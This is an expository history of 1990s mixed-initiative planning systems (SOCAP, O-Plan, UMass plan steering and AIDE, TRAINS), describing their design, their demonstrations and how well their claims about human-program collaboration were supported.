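SRI would have preferred an automated analysis of the plans' effectiveness, but no tool for that existed, so it settled for four sets of questions. Did the program work the way an operational user would? How did its plans compare with those of human planners? How fast was it, and could it handle the amount of knowledge needed for a campaign somewhat smaller than Desert Storm? Were any essential features missing?

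The first demonstration, at Rome Laboratory in November 1994, produced little feedback because the visitors had also come to see other projects. SRI held another in Washington in March 1995 for two officers from Checkmate, an Air Force planning group that used the Air Campaign Planning Tool. An SRI researcher operated the software while the officers watched and commented.

Colonel Bob Plebanek, whose comments make up nearly all of the recorded feedback, found the display of links between tasks useful. But he had difficulty following the planner's actions and was uncomfortable giving up control to a "black box". He wanted to know which criteria the program used to make its choices, and to see the advantages and disadvantages of the alternatives. He also said that the commander's style should be able to influence the plan. SRI's later work on giving advice to SIPE-2 partly met this request.

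SRI was unsure whether the colonel saw any role for a fully automatic planner in this part of the work. Its impression was that officers would accept one that kept them informed in military terms and let them override decisions they disliked. The colonel suggested using the technology to set priorities among tasks, which a low-ranking staff member was doing subjectively, and to get the most value from limited resources. He seems to have been willing to let a program make judgements as long as he could see the grounds for them.

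The evaluation was more useful for identifying missing features than for answering the other questions. SRI decided to add explanations of the planner's choices before adding more military knowledge. The report of the March session gives no planning times and no comparison with human plans. The session is also weak evidence about SOCAP as SRI had originally designed it, because the colonel was reacting to the automatic mode. The experiment couldn't show whether he would have been more comfortable making the choices himself as the plan developed or would have found that slow.

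### The cost of encoding military knowledge

However well its interface worked, SOCAP could not plan anything until somebody had written down the operators, objects and facts. Skidmore, who otherwise praises the system, says that each new scenario required a great deal of this information, and that the way an engineer encoded it affected both the quality of the plans and the speed of planning. An expert in SIPE-2 could take advantage of that, but an officer who wanted to add a new type of operation during a crisis could not.

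Desimone explained to the officers who asked for tools to write operators why these would be hard to provide. The tools would have to check that a new operator's preconditions and effects were correct, and that it did not interfere with existing operators. On Pacifica, for example, someone might add an operator that lets one truck collect people from two towns in a single journey. If they recorded the effect on the first town but forgot the second, SIPE-2 would send another truck to the second town, which was already empty.

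SRI had several replies. Wilkins reports that the brewery application took only six person-months, three to extend the planner and three to encode and debug a problem with some 2,000 facts. SRI pointed out that its military knowledge base was reusable, and that other groups in the initiative had used a version without sensitive information for their own tests. SRI had also begun to build an editor for operators.

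The air campaign experiment shows roughly how far reuse went. Although the new problem was also military, SRI had to write a new scenario, rules of engagement and operators for seven kinds of air task. SRI had proposed spending a little over three weeks encoding this knowledge, and the result covered only a small part of what a real scenario would contain. Small demonstrations were evidently feasible, but nobody had worked out how much work it would take to encode a full campaign or keep the knowledge up to date.

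Other critics doubted that operators could capture military judgement at all. They argued that people do not devise courses of action by breaking tasks down level by level, and that SIPE-2 could not represent principles such as economy of force. SRI answered that these critics were overlooking SOCAP's most promising uses, which were preparing complicated input for simulators, exploring "what if" questions and doing tedious detailed planning. This defence is reasonable, but it concedes part of the criticism by presenting SOCAP mainly as an assistant that works out the consequences of an officer's ideas, with much less emphasis on its ability to generate ideas itself.

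Whether such an assistant was worth the cost of the encoding depended on how much time it saved and whether it improved the plans. SRI could not find out, because the automated analysis of plan effectiveness it wanted to do needed more encoded knowledge than the contract could pay for.

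## O-Plan: person and planner constraining the same plan

SOCAP let an officer make some of the choices that SIPE-2 would otherwise have made. Edinburgh's O-Plan gave the person a more equal role. The user and the program work on the same partial plan by the same means, and neither has priority in the architecture. Tate calls this mutual constraining because each side's additions limit which plans are still possible.

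In the two-truck evacuation of Abyss and Barnacle, if an official wants the students out first, 16 of the 24 possible sequences of departures remain. Suppose the program then finds that one truck can't make both Barnacle trips before the aircraft leaves. Assigning those trips to different trucks leaves eight sequences. The official does not have to calculate driving times or tell the program why the students should go first.

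### The agenda and the planning cycle

A plan in O-Plan has three layers. The middle layer contains the plan entities, which are mostly actions, such as a trip to Abyss, and are the part users usually want to work with. The layer below contains detailed constraints, such as those on timing, fuel and the choice of truck. The top layer is the agenda, a list of issues to settle before the plan is complete. Because the agenda is part of the plan, a person or another program can take over an unfinished or even inconsistent plan and see what still needs attention.

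Planning repeats one cycle until the plan is finished:

1. The controller picks an entry from the agenda, such as "move the people from Abyss to Delta".
2. The controller starts a plan modification operator that can deal with this entry. Despite the name, this is a routine that changes the plan, and has nothing to do with the operators that describe actions.
3. The routine makes the change, for example by adding a truck journey.
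4. Constraint managers, which are separate routines for time, resources, objects and so on, work out the detailed consequences. They report any problem to the routine that made the change, or put it on the agenda.

Unlike SIPE-2, which normally worked level by level, O-Plan's controller could take up any entry that was ready. A good order can save a lot of searching. *O-Plan Project Evaluation Experiments* (Drabble, Lydiard and Tate, 1997) describes several ordering rules the Edinburgh group tried, including one that put entries with only one possible solution first, but no fixed rule helped on every problem. Making the forced choices first wastes time if some other entry is bound to fail.

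Tate insists that the constraint managers never make decisions. When three trips overlap and there are only two trucks, a SIPE-2 critic repairs the conflict itself. O-Plan's manager for such choices only reports that the trucks have run out, and a plan modification operator or the user has to decide which trip should wait. Drabble and colleagues improved this manager so that it detected such cases early, and some problems became practical to solve for the first time.

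Tate makes this separation so that the user can keep a simple picture of who is changing what. He compares PLANIT, an earlier Edinburgh planning assistant, to a spreadsheet because the user changes one part of the plan and the program updates the parts that depend on it.

### How the user enters the cycle

Users change the plan through a component called KS-USER, short for "knowledge source: user". ("Knowledge source" is O-Plan's own term for a plan modification operator.) To the rest of the program, KS-USER is one more routine that can alter the plan, and it has to follow the same rules. It has three modes:

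- **The user asks to intervene.** Pressing a button puts a KS-USER entry on the agenda, normally with high priority. When its turn comes, the user can inspect the plan and restrict open choices. The changes are provisional, so the user can try a series of decisions and then abandon them.
- **The system asks the user.** If a truck has to be chosen and the settings reserve that choice for the user, the program puts its own KS-USER entry on the agenda. If the user declines to choose, the decision goes back to the program.
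- **Another agent asks for a service.** The person or program that set the task may want to see the plan or a picture of the expected situation. KS-USER provides the view without changing anything.

A user can also delegate by adding an agenda entry for work that the program does better. When Tate described this design in 1994, the working version of KS-USER handled only the third mode, and parts of the other modes were elsewhere in the program. A later demonstration showed users intervening and answering the planner's requests.

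Tate identifies four places where either the person or the program could take the initiative, each with its own default:

| What has to be decided | Default | Where O-Plan handles it |
|---|---|---|
| The task, the options to analyse and who has authority | A person decides | Task assignment |
| What to work on next | The program follows preset priorities, and a person can override them | Controller |
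| What to add to the plan or relax | Either may act as opportunities arise | Plan modification operators, including KS-USER |
| What follows in detail from a decision | The program calculates it, and a person may help to speed this up | Constraint managers |

The order in which parts of the evacuation are planned can differ from the order in which they happen, though the two are easy to confuse. If a user tells the controller to plan the Barnacle trips first, trucks are assigned to those trips first, but the trips may still leave last. To get the students out first, the user must add an ordering constraint to the plan. Tate treats setting the planning order and adding constraints to the plan as separate user roles, partly to make clear what a user intends by an action.

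The defaults are design decisions, and Tate does not present them as findings about what people do well. The even-handed architecture also does not determine how much control a person has in practice, because someone still has to set the priorities and choose which decisions the program must refer to the user.

### One intervention on Pacifica

Drabble and Tate, in *O-Plan Mixed Initiative Planning Capabilities and Protocols*, give a script for evacuating Abyss, Barnacle and Calypso with trucks and helicopters. The user begins by setting the planner to ask about three things: which operator to use, which object to use, and what to do when a plan fails. The planning then goes as follows:

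1. The controller takes up the evacuation of Abyss. Two operators could achieve it, one with ground transport and one with helicopters, so the program displays both.
2. Before answering, the user presses the button to intervene, which queues a KS-USER entry. The user then chooses ground transport. This adds a truck journey to the plan but leaves open which truck will make it.
3. KS-USER runs. The user looks up the open choice of truck and sees that there are two candidates.
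4. The user types the name of one truck and commits the change. The constraint manager works out what this implies for the choices still open.
5. For Barnacle, the user chooses helicopters and leaves the program to pick one. For Calypso, the user chooses ground transport and switches the choice of objects to automatic. The program should now pick the other truck, because the user's truck is busy with Abyss.

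O-Plan could satisfy most of the remaining conditions by itself, but two failed. One concerned the choice of a suitable truck, and the other required the truck to be in the right place at the start of the mission. O-Plan could not repair the current plan, so it had to go back to an alternative it had kept. The user could have chosen the alternative, but in the script the user left the choice to O-Plan both times. O-Plan then completed the plan.

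The way O-Plan stores alternatives affects how binding a user's decision is. When a user selects one of two trucks, O-Plan is designed to keep the other as an alternative so that the search does not lose possible solutions. If the user's version later fails, the program could in principle go back and use the truck the user passed over. Drabble and Tate distinguish changing the order in which the planner tries its choices from removing choices altogether. A user who means "only this truck" needs to remove the other one, but the difference is easy to miss when both actions consist of picking a truck from a list.

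O-Plan could also solve the problem without help, but it took considerably more cycles than with the user's choices. This comparison leaves out the time the user spent reading menus and making decisions. The script also told the user what to choose, so the result shows that good choices can shorten the search, but not that a person would make good choices unaided. The user's plan also differed from the one O-Plan found alone, mixing trucks and helicopters to get people out quickly at a higher cost than the cheapest option.

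### Losing track of the plan

Drabble and Tate admit that O-Plan was awkward to use. Users easily lost their way, and even those with a clear aim found it hard to steer the planner. Some of the problems were minor interface flaws. For instance, when the planner was set to ask the user, the settings menu read "auto", apparently because each button showed the setting it would switch to.

A more serious problem arose when the program moved between alternative plans while the user was still working on one. Drabble and Tate had seen this before with an older Edinburgh planner that helped naval staff plan how to resupply ships at sea. Once users had started assigning particular ships, their later decisions depended on the tactic they had in mind. If the planner jumped to another alternative, users quickly became confused. The developers added a "jotter" for notes about the tactic, which changed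 along with the plan on display. The notes reminded users of the tactic behind each plan, but users still had little control over when the planner jumped.

O-Plan had a similar notepad and the same weakness. Users could not tell the program to stay with a particular plan, and it did not distinguish the few options that mattered to a user from the many temporary versions it created during its search. Drabble and Tate list 11 kinds of interaction and mark those that the demonstration could show. The three left unmarked all concern the user's control over alternative plans. Users could therefore control individual decisions in detail but had little control over which plan those decisions applied to.

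### What a user means by a change

Even when a person and a program work on the same plan, the program may be unable to interpret a change the person makes. Tate reproduces an example that Drew McDermott raised after a meeting of the initiative's working group on mixed-initiative planning. A user likes a plan except that C-5A aircraft, the largest in the fleet, carry boxes of rations in its early stages. The user crosses them out and runs the scheduler again. The program then needs a way to avoid making the same choice again.

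The program already counts a penalty for using these aircraft on such cargo, so it could treat the edit as a request for a larger penalty. Suppose the penalty is 5 and the best alternative carries a penalty of 8 because it delays another delivery. If the program raises the first penalty to 7, the C-5As stay in the plan, and a user who can't see the penalties won't understand why. The program could instead forbid the aircraft outright, but it would then accept the alternative even if its penalty were 80, possibly without either the user or the program detecting how much worse the plan had become.

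Tate proposes that the user open a new option, exclude the C-5A from carrying rations in part of that option, and let the program consider others if it proves infeasible. This is better than silently changing a penalty, because the user can see what the restriction does and the original plan is still there for comparison, though the user has to make that comparison. Tate says that O-Plan does not guarantee an optimal plan, so a poor result in the new option might come from the search rather than the restriction. He considers it more problematic for the program to learn a general preference from a single crossed-out aircraft, and suggests that users should be able to give a reason for the change.

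### Authority to plan and authority to act

Military staffs need permission to make a plan as well as to carry it out. *Authority Management* (Tate 1993) bases its model on the orders that the US Joint Chiefs of Staff issue in a crisis. A warning order permits an outline plan and a planning order permits a detailed one, but neither permits action. An alert order also allows the forces to mobilise, and an execute order allows them to carry out every phase. One reason to control planning separately is that news of a plan can change the situation. Preparing a plan and making it public may be enough to deter a threat.

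Tate wanted O-Plan to grant these permissions by option, by phase of the operation and by level of detail. On Pacifica, a commander could ask for a detailed deployment plan under one course of action and only an outline under another, without permitting mobilisation to start under either. When the planner reached the permitted level of detail in a phase, it would stop and leave the remaining work on the agenda. If the commander later extended the permission, planning could resume from there.

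Edinburgh implemented only part of this scheme. Drabble and Tate, in *O-Plan*, show a menu with separate entries for planning and execution. In their example, O-Plan may plan every phase to any level of detail but may not execute anything. That paper and Tate's *Multi-agent Planning via Mutually Constraining the Space of Behaviour* both describe the fuller scheme as future work. A later web demonstration let a user limit the level of detail separately for each course of action. None of these accounts describes a trial in which someone released one phase for execution and held back another, so the evidence for separate authority over execution is limited to the design and the menu entry.

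### The task assigner and the comparison table

The Edinburgh group's later work concentrated on two human roles. The task assigner sets the requirements for each course of action and chooses the criteria for judging the results. The human planner refines the plans by adding constraints, and may split one course of action into several options. Together they fill in a table with a column for each course of action and a row for each criterion. Tate's *A Planning Agent on the World Wide Web* presents a version that anyone could use from a web browser, with forms for setting the tasks. Tate expected the two people to talk by telephone or video while sharing the display.

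Tate, Dalton and Levine, in *Generation of Multiple Qualitatively Different Plan Options*, work through an example. There are injured people in all three towns on Pacifica and a deadline for treating them. While the task assigner is comparing plans, an explosion at Barnacle's power station causes a gas leak, possibly the work of terrorists who have planted other bombs. The table develops like this:

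| Tasks | Weather assumed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Evacuate the injured from all three towns | Clear | Meets the deadline |
| The same | Storm | Finishes right on the deadline |
| The same, plus repairing the leak and dealing with any bombs | Storm | Misses the deadline |
| Send medical teams to all three towns, plus the leak and bombs | Storm | Meets the deadline |
| Evacuate Barnacle, send medical teams to the other towns, plus the leak and bombs | Storm | Finishes just before the deadline |

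The fourth plan works because the task assigner realises that the injured need treatment and that evacuation is only one way to provide it. O-Plan could not have made this change itself, because evacuation was part of its task. The fifth plan accounts for the extra danger to people who remain in Barnacle, which a comparison of finishing times would not show.

Coloured lights show the state of each plan: green for complete, orange for warnings and red for issues that need attention. Most of the warnings on the fourth plan mean that it uses all the available resources of some kind. The task assigner accepts them, and the lights turn green.

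The task assigner also has to supply most of the variety in the table, here by changing the tasks and the weather. O-Plan looks for a valid plan and generates alternatives only when necessary, so two columns with the same requirements and assumptions would be unlikely to differ usefully. Other software could supply the criteria. Drabble and Tate describe a link to EXPECT, a University of Southern California program that evaluated O-Plan's plans on matters such as the number of airports and support staff they needed and when the deployment would be complete. Work on using EXPECT's criteria to guide O-Plan's search was still under way.

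This version is much easier to follow than the list of open choices in the earlier demonstration, but it gives the person a different job. The task assigner decides what the plan must achieve and under which assumptions, and O-Plan decides how to achieve it. The web demonstration did not yet include the human planner, who would have made decisions inside the plan. Tate and colleagues call adding that role the most important item left to do. The demonstration therefore covers setting tasks and comparing results, but not the joint work on a partial plan that Tate had originally proposed.

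### A common form for plans

For people and programs to constrain the same plan, they need a common way of writing it down. Edinburgh's format, I-N-OVA (pronounced as in "innovate"), stands for issues, nodes, orderings, variables and auxiliary constraints. The Pacifica plan might include one of each:

- Issue: decide how to evacuate Barnacle.
- Node: include a truck trip to Abyss.
- Ordering: the trip ends before the aircraft leaves.
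- Variable: the truck going to Abyss is not the one going to Calypso.
- Auxiliary constraint: the trip needs a certain amount of fuel, or permission from the commander.

Nodes specify what the plan contains, and the other constraints limit how those parts can fit together. The issues are passed along with the rest of the plan, so a program that receives it also receives a list of the decisions still open. In *Multi-agent Planning*, Tate proposes to control a program's initiative by specifying which types of issue it may handle and which constraints it may change. The Edinburgh group was exploring this with the University of Rochester so that O-Plan would work on the same option as the user, which would have addressed the problem of users getting lost.

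The successor, I-N-C-A, groups the detailed constraints together and adds annotations that record the reasons for decisions. In McDermott's example, a user could note why the C-5As should not carry rations, so that whoever revised the plan later would know. In *&lt;I-N-C-A&gt;*, Tate also phrases the issues as questions. They had been phrased as things to do, which people confused with the actions in the plan.

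Tate reports that in some practical situations people raised and answered the issues and decided which nodes to add, while the software kept the detailed constraints consistent. Both people and software added annotations. This is close to the division of work he had proposed for O-Plan, but he doesn't say how many situations or users the observation covers, or whether other arrangements worked less well.

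### How Edinburgh evaluated O-Plan

The project gave a major demonstration each year. In the first, O-Plan generated plans from the scenario of one of the initiative's IFDs, and *O-Plan Project Evaluation Experiments and Results* (Drabble, Tate and Dalton, 1995) includes this demonstration among its experiments. The demonstrations involved many smaller experiments, but Drabble and colleagues acknowledge that nobody recorded these as results. Most of the project's experiments had served immediate needs. For example, one demonstration called for four trucks when the planner had severe problems with more than three.

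Drabble and colleagues describe 11 experiments from the project, ten of which concern how quickly O-Plan finds a solution. One of the ten relates to a criticism of SOCAP. Some people in the initiative believed that planners like SOCAP could not find plans in which a single action serves two purposes. Ginsberg, a researcher at the University of Oregon, supplied a small evacuation problem that required such a plan, and O-Plan solved it, so the limitation was not inherent in automated planning. O-Plan did not automatically prefer such plans, and the Edinburgh group argued that it should not always prefer them, because relying on one action for several purposes can make a plan more fragile.

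The remaining experiment tested whether O-Plan could support mixed-initiative planning. The Pacifica evacuation was run with different divisions of decisions between the user and the program, and the planner was interrupted while it was running. Drabble and colleagues conclude that O-Plan could support a wide range of user roles. They classify the experiment as a validation, meaning a test of whether a technique can do a job at all. They don't report the number of participants, planning times or any comparison with people who planned without O-Plan.

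No controlled study of people using O-Plan appears to have been published. The demonstrations showed that a user could make decisions inside a working planner and that the planner could continue from them. Whether users would produce better plans this way, or produce them faster, remained untested, and Drabble and Tate's own account of users losing their way gives some reason to doubt it.

Tate later defended the general approach in *Using Planning to Adapt to Dynamic Environments*, with evidence from outside the project. He argues that experts in crises work in ways that resemble hierarchical planning: they expand an outline where necessary, run through the plan in their heads and accept the first option that is good enough. He concludes that people should be able to understand such a planner, and that faster but less transparent solvers can work inside it. The resemblance makes this plausible,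 but the users who got lost on Pacifica were also using a hierarchical planner.

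## Plan steering: testing people, a program, and both together

The work on SOCAP and O-Plan left open whether a person and a program do better together than either does alone. Paul Cohen's group at the University of Massachusetts reported a comparison of all three arrangements, on the narrower problem of keeping a transport plan on course once it was under way. The group called this plan steering: a person or program predicts failures in a running plan and changes the plan to avoid them. (CPEF also monitored running plans.)

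In 1996 the group reported that mixed-initiative plan steering had worked better in its experiments than steering by people or programs alone. If the experiments support this claim, they would be the initiative's most direct evidence that sharing control improves results.

### Why a running plan goes wrong unnoticed

Oates and Cohen (1994) write in *Toward a Plan Steering Agent* that when a transport plan involves hundreds or thousands of events, it can be hard or impossible to tell whether they are unfolding as intended, or to judge what a change to the plan would do. They call a situation "pathological" if the plan can no longer reach its goals, or will reach them too slowly.

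A small invented case shows the problem. A port can unload two ships a day, and the schedule brings in two ships on each of days 1 to 4. A storm then holds up the first four ships until day 3:

| Day | Ships arriving | Ships unloaded | Ships still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The port finishes two days late, and ships wait a total of ten ship-days in the queue. No ship is waiting on day 1, but anyone who adds up the expected arrivals can already predict the queue.

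Suppose a second port also unloads two ships a day, and going there takes an extra day. If someone diverts the four delayed ships there, they arrive on day 4, and the port finishes unloading them on day 5. The detour adds four ship-days of delay and the queue at the second port adds two, so the total falls from ten to six.

But if two other ships are already due at the second port on day 4 and two more on day 5, the same diversion causes the last ship to leave the queue on day 7, a day later than if nobody had intervened. A dispatcher looking only at the first port would think the change had worked.

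The ships have to turn before anyone can be sure that the storm will delay them. If they would have arrived on schedule anyway, diverting them wastes four ship-days. If the probability of delay is *p* and the second port is otherwise empty, doing nothing loses 10*p* ship-days on average, and diverting loses 6*p* + 4(1 − *p*). Diverting is therefore better only when *p* is above one half. A program that warns earlier will usually give more false alarms. The group had worked on this problem before; Cohen's list of publications includes a 1992 paper on early warnings of plan failure and false positives.

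### What the program did

Oates and Cohen's program monitored the plan, detected or predicted trouble, and worked out changes to avoid it. The version they tested performed schedule maintenance, which they describe as a task related to plan steering. In another paper, from 1994, they call it a first step.

The program had limited knowledge of transport and used simple rules of thumb. According to the paper's abstract, it still significantly improved throughput, the amount a network moves in a given time. The abstract doesn't give the size of the improvement or the baseline, though the natural baseline would be the same network without steering.

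A program that forecasts queues is attractive partly because it needs far less encoded knowledge than SOCAP did, since someone else has already made the plan. But it cannot distinguish important delays from unimportant ones, so a rule that diverts ships whenever the program forecasts a long queue treats a cargo of medicine the same as a cargo of tents.

### Did the combination do better?

The abstract of the 1994 conference paper neither confirms nor contradicts the 1996 claim, because it describes a program improving throughput and mentions no human participants. The comparison most likely comes from two companion papers, also from 1994. Oates and Cohen presented *Mixed-Initiative Schedule Maintenance* at the initiative's workshop in Tucson and *Evaluation of a Mixed-Initiative Approach to Schedule Maintenance* at a workshop on manufacturing schedules.

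In its short statement of the result, the group does not give the number of participants, their scheduling experience, the size of the difference or the statistical test, all of which a reader would need to judge the result. The group also does not say which decisions people improved and which they made worse, and that information would be the most useful to anyone designing such a system.

Suppose the program proposes ten diversions, of which seven help and three do harm, all by the same amount. If the program acts on all ten, the net gain is four. A person who blocks two harmful diversions and one helpful one raises the net gain to five. A more suspicious person might block one harmful diversion and four helpful ones, which lowers it to one. Averaging over several participants could hide this difference in how people use the same veto.

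People could also have helped in other ways, such as noticing trouble that the program's heuristics missed. The right design depends on how they helped. If people mainly caught bad proposals, the program should present its proposals for approval and explain them, but a screen full of proposals might distract people from the network itself if their main contribution was noticing things the program had overlooked.

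The strength of the program also matters. The program in the 1994 conference paper was deliberately simple, so people may have had many easy mistakes to correct. A better program would leave fewer. The person and program together might then outperform the person alone by more, but outperform the program alone by less or not at all. A result from one program and one network isn't enough to show how people and programs should share the work in general.

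### How far a simulated network carries

Experiments on a simulator had an advantage over the demonstrations of SOCAP and O-Plan because an experimenter could run the same storm and schedule three times, once for each way of working, and compare the results. A military staff could not repeat a deployment this way.

Forecasts also tend to be more accurate in a simulator than in a real deployment. The simulator moves its ships by fixed rules, and a steering program written for it can use much the same rules to predict where they will be. In a real deployment, position reports come in late, crews work at different speeds, and ports close for reasons that no model includes, so the program would raise more false alarms or miss more trouble. People would probably be more valuable there, but they would also have worse information, so tests in a simulator cannot show whether people and program together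 would still do best.

Throughput is convenient because the simulator can count it, but it measures only part of a dispatcher's job. A dispatcher who holds a berth open for an urgent ship lowers throughput slightly and may be making the right decision. If the comparison used throughput alone, it would have counted that decision as a mistake.

The 1996 claim is therefore credible but weakly supported. The group had a working program, a setting that allowed a fair comparison, and a clearly stated result. Without the numbers, the claim is good evidence that mixed control can win on one simulated problem, but weak evidence of how often or by how much it would win elsewhere.

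### AIDE: a planner for exploring data

The group's second mixed-initiative system, AIDE (an Assistant for Intelligent Data Exploration), dealt with a problem whose goal was unclear. Robert St. Amant and Cohen had been working on it since 1993. It helped people with exploratory data analysis, in which an analyst looks for patterns in data before deciding which hypotheses to test.

Exploration is hard to automate because there are so many possible relationships to examine. With 20 variables there are 190 pairs to compare, and examining each pair alongside a third variable raises the number to 3,420. Many of the patterns found will also be due to chance. Even if none of the 190 pairs were really related, a test at the usual 5% level would flag nine or ten of them.

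The analyst also faces choices at each step. Suppose a plot of cargo weight against unloading time shows two separate clusters of points. The analyst could divide the data by port and examine each part, or mathematically transform one variable. Either choice leads to more decisions, such as where to divide the data and when to stop.

AIDE used two kinds of routine to make these choices. Some worked upwards from the data, picking out simple observations and suggestive signs, such as the two clouds. Others then pursued goals, building fuller descriptions of whatever looked promising. According to *Building an EDA Assistant* (St. Amant and Cohen, 1997), AIDE's library of stored plans contained strategies for finding and interpreting suggestive signs, choosing and carrying out suitable techniques, and combining separate results into a larger picture. The library served much the same purpose as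 the operators in SIPE-2, but with statistical procedures instead of military movements.

The user could direct the exploration or override AIDE's decisions. *Massive Data Sets and Artificial Intelligence Planning* explains that the user could also leave AIDE to run unattended. In *Intelligent support for exploratory data analysis*, St Amant and Cohen place AIDE between ordinary statistical packages, which need guidance at every step, and autonomous systems, which make decisions without the user.

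### Finding one's way through the decisions

When a program explores by itself, the person comes back to find the work in a different state and may not know how it got there. O-Plan's users had already run into this problem.

St. Amant's *Navigation and Planning in a Mixed-Initiative User Interface* (1997) treats problem-solving as a kind of navigation. Its planner sometimes acts as a tool that the user applies to a specific task and sometimes solves problems independently. Ideally, St. Amant writes, the user can delegate the details and still guide and review the decisions. In the cargo example, an analyst who returned to find the data divided by port would want to see that dividing it had been a decision, go back to that point and try the transformation instead.

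St. Amant used the approach in two applications, exploring statistical data and laying out dialog boxes. They have little in common except a large number of possible next steps, which suggests that the navigation problem comes from shared exploration and is not specific to statistics.

### Keeping the person and the program on the same goal

The Massachusetts group found it hard to keep the analyst and AIDE working toward the same goals and informed of each other's progress. This may be because a discovery in data analysis often changes what is worth looking for, whereas in plan steering the person and the program were both trying to keep cargo moving, and nothing they discovered was likely to change that. An analyst who notices that one port's records are unreliable may lose interest in unloading times and start checking the records. AIDE would go on refining its description of unloading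 times unless the analyst thought to redirect it.

Giving the program more independence makes this worse. If the user approves every step, the user and the program can't diverge much, but the user does most of the work. A program that runs unattended saves more effort, but it can also spend longer on a question that no longer interests anyone.

St. Amant and Cohen published an evaluation of AIDE in 1997, *Evaluation of a Semi-Autonomous Assistant for Exploratory Data Analysis*. The abstracts of their design papers don't include the evaluation's results. Those abstracts support the claim that users could share control with AIDE, but they don't establish that users analysed data better with its help.

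Later studies of other systems give reason not to assume that mixed initiative helps. In *The Effects of Mixed-Initiative Visualization Systems on Exploratory Data Analysis*, Ottley and Kern divided participants into groups to test a system that adapted its display to help them explore large datasets. They found little to no evidence that it significantly affected how people interacted with the data or how usable they found the system. This null result doesn't prove that the help was worthless, especially if the groups were small, but it shows that giving a program some of the initiative can leave users no better off.

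Aligning the goals of analyst and assistant was also still a problem nearly three decades after AIDE. In *How Do Data Analysts Respond to AI Assistance*, Gu (2024) observed 13 analysts in a Wizard-of-Oz study, in which a hidden person plays some or all of the program's part. How helpful a planning suggestion was depended on subtle features of the situation, and Gu identified goal alignment as something designers need to address.

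One remedy is to put the program's plan where the user can edit it. *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* tested two ways to do this with 18 people, each of whom also used an ordinary conversational assistant. One version broke the problem into steps with editable assumptions and code. The other divided the whole problem into editable assumptions, a plan and code. Users reported significantly greater control with both versions than with the conversational assistant. That feeling is worth having, but users can feel in control and still produce a poor analysis.

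## TRAINS: planning train routes by conversation

SOCAP and O-Plan showed users the decisions the planner had reached, usually as a list of options. The TRAINS systems, built in the same years at the University of Rochester, let people describe the change they wanted in ordinary English. The program then had to work out which part of the plan they meant and how to change it.

According to *The TRAINS project* (1994), the group built a demonstration system every year, each focused on one dialogue that illustrated part of its research. The group designed TRAINS-95 so that people who had never seen the system could also use it. Ferguson and colleagues report that more than 100 people had done so at conferences, workshops and experiments. They name ARPA and Rome Laboratory among the project's funders.

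The user sees a map of cities and rail lines in eastern North America and has to get several trains to several cities. Bad weather or track repairs may delay traffic. Each of the five main tasks in the experiments had three trains and three destinations. Any train could go to any city, so there were six ways to pair trains with cities, not counting the choice of routes.

### From words and clicks to a changed plan

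When a user says "Now let's go from Atlanta up to Syracuse", TRAINS-95 handles the sentence in stages:

1. A speech recogniser turns the sound into words. The Rochester group used one from Carnegie Mellon that had been trained on airline reservations, so its vocabulary included "Riyadh" and "movie". A second program corrects likely errors, using statistics from earlier sessions. Typed sentences skip this stage.
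2. A parser turns the words into speech acts, which represent what a person does by saying something, such as suggesting, asking, confirming or rejecting. If it cannot parse the whole sentence, it pieces together whatever fragments it can.
3. A reference module links words such as "Atlanta" or "it" to particular cities and trains.
4. A set of rules, tried in order of priority, decides what the speech act means at this point in the conversation. Even a fragment such as "from Avon" may be enough to show that the user wants to add something to the plan.
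5. The problem solver turns the request into a change to the plan, and a route planner looks for a path. If a route already exists, the program looks for a new one that changes it as little as possible.
6. A generator presents the result on the map, in speech or both. To warn of track repairs, for example, it flashes the track red and describes the problem aloud.

Mouse clicks also went to the parser, because the group treated every kind of input as language. In practice this worked better for words than for clicks. Ferguson, Allen and colleagues (1996) describe the next version's handling of clicks as "still somewhat ad hoc" in *The Design and Implementation of the TRAINS-96 System*.

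They also give an example of how speech acts help when the recogniser makes mistakes. A user said, "Okay now let's take the last train and go from Albany to Milwaukee." The recogniser lost the destination and garbled the middle of the sentence. The parser didn't need a complete sentence, so it still found a confirmation of the previous step and a request to go from Albany. The program could then accept the earlier route and ask about the new one.

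When a user wanted to change the plan, TRAINS-96 had to work out which change they meant. Its problem solver had separate operations for starting a new part of the plan and for refining, extending, modifying, cancelling or undoing existing parts. Suppose a train has a route from Chicago to Montreal and the user mentions Albany as a destination. Extending the plan sends the train on from Montreal to Albany, while modifying it drops Montreal and sends the train from Chicago to Albany. A short or badly recognised sentence could easily fit either operation.

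TRAINS-96 chose between interpretations by trying each one out before changing the plan and giving it two scores. The recognition score showed whether the request made sense for the part of the plan under discussion, and the answer score showed whether the program could carry it out. For example, a request for a route that is too long for the route planner makes sense even though the program can't satisfy it. The program should then ask the user for help with the route, since repeating the request wouldn't solve the problem.

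### Proposing a route early

From recordings of people planning together, Ferguson and colleagues derived a cycle of four steps, and they built a simple version of it into TRAINS-95:

1. **Focus.** Identify the goal to work on, such as getting a train to Detroit.
2. **Gather constraints.** Collect what the solution must satisfy: which train to use, which cities to pass through, what the user prefers.
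3. **Propose a solution.** Generate one as soon as this can be done efficiently.
4. **Criticise, correct or accept.** If someone suggests a change, go back to step 2. If the solution seems acceptable, go back to step 1 with another goal.

SIPE-2 also alternated between adding to a plan and checking it for problems, but TRAINS-95 differs in step 3. A least-commitment planner would record that a train goes from Chicago to Detroit and leave the route open. TRAINS-95 picks a route at once and draws it on the map, so the user can object to a specific route.

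This suits a user who can recognise a bad route more easily than specify a good one in advance. It also lets the program bring up things nobody has mentioned. For example, it can draw a route through a city with delays and point them out, even if the user hasn't said whether travel time matters.

A program that proposes routes early will often propose something wrong, and the user must then be able to correct it. A least-commitment planner that hasn't chosen a route has nothing to undo. The success of early proposals therefore depends on how reliably the program can tell a correction from an acceptance or a new request, and how well it can then change the plan. Ferguson and colleagues also acknowledge that the strategy would need generalising for larger plans, which are hard to present in a way that people can criticise.

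### The Detroit, Syracuse and Montreal session

Ferguson and colleagues published a complete session with TRAINS-95. The trains were in Chicago, Atlanta and Philadelphia, and the user wanted one in each of Detroit, Syracuse and Montreal. The table shows who moved the planning forward at each turn.

| Turn | What happened | Who took the initiative | Step in the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User named the three destinations | User | Focus |
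| 2 | Program highlighted them on the map | Nobody new: it followed the user | Acknowledgement |
| 3 | User sent the Chicago train to Detroit | User | Focus and constraints |
| 4 | Program drew a route through Toledo and warned that bad weather there would add five hours | Program | Proposal and criticism |
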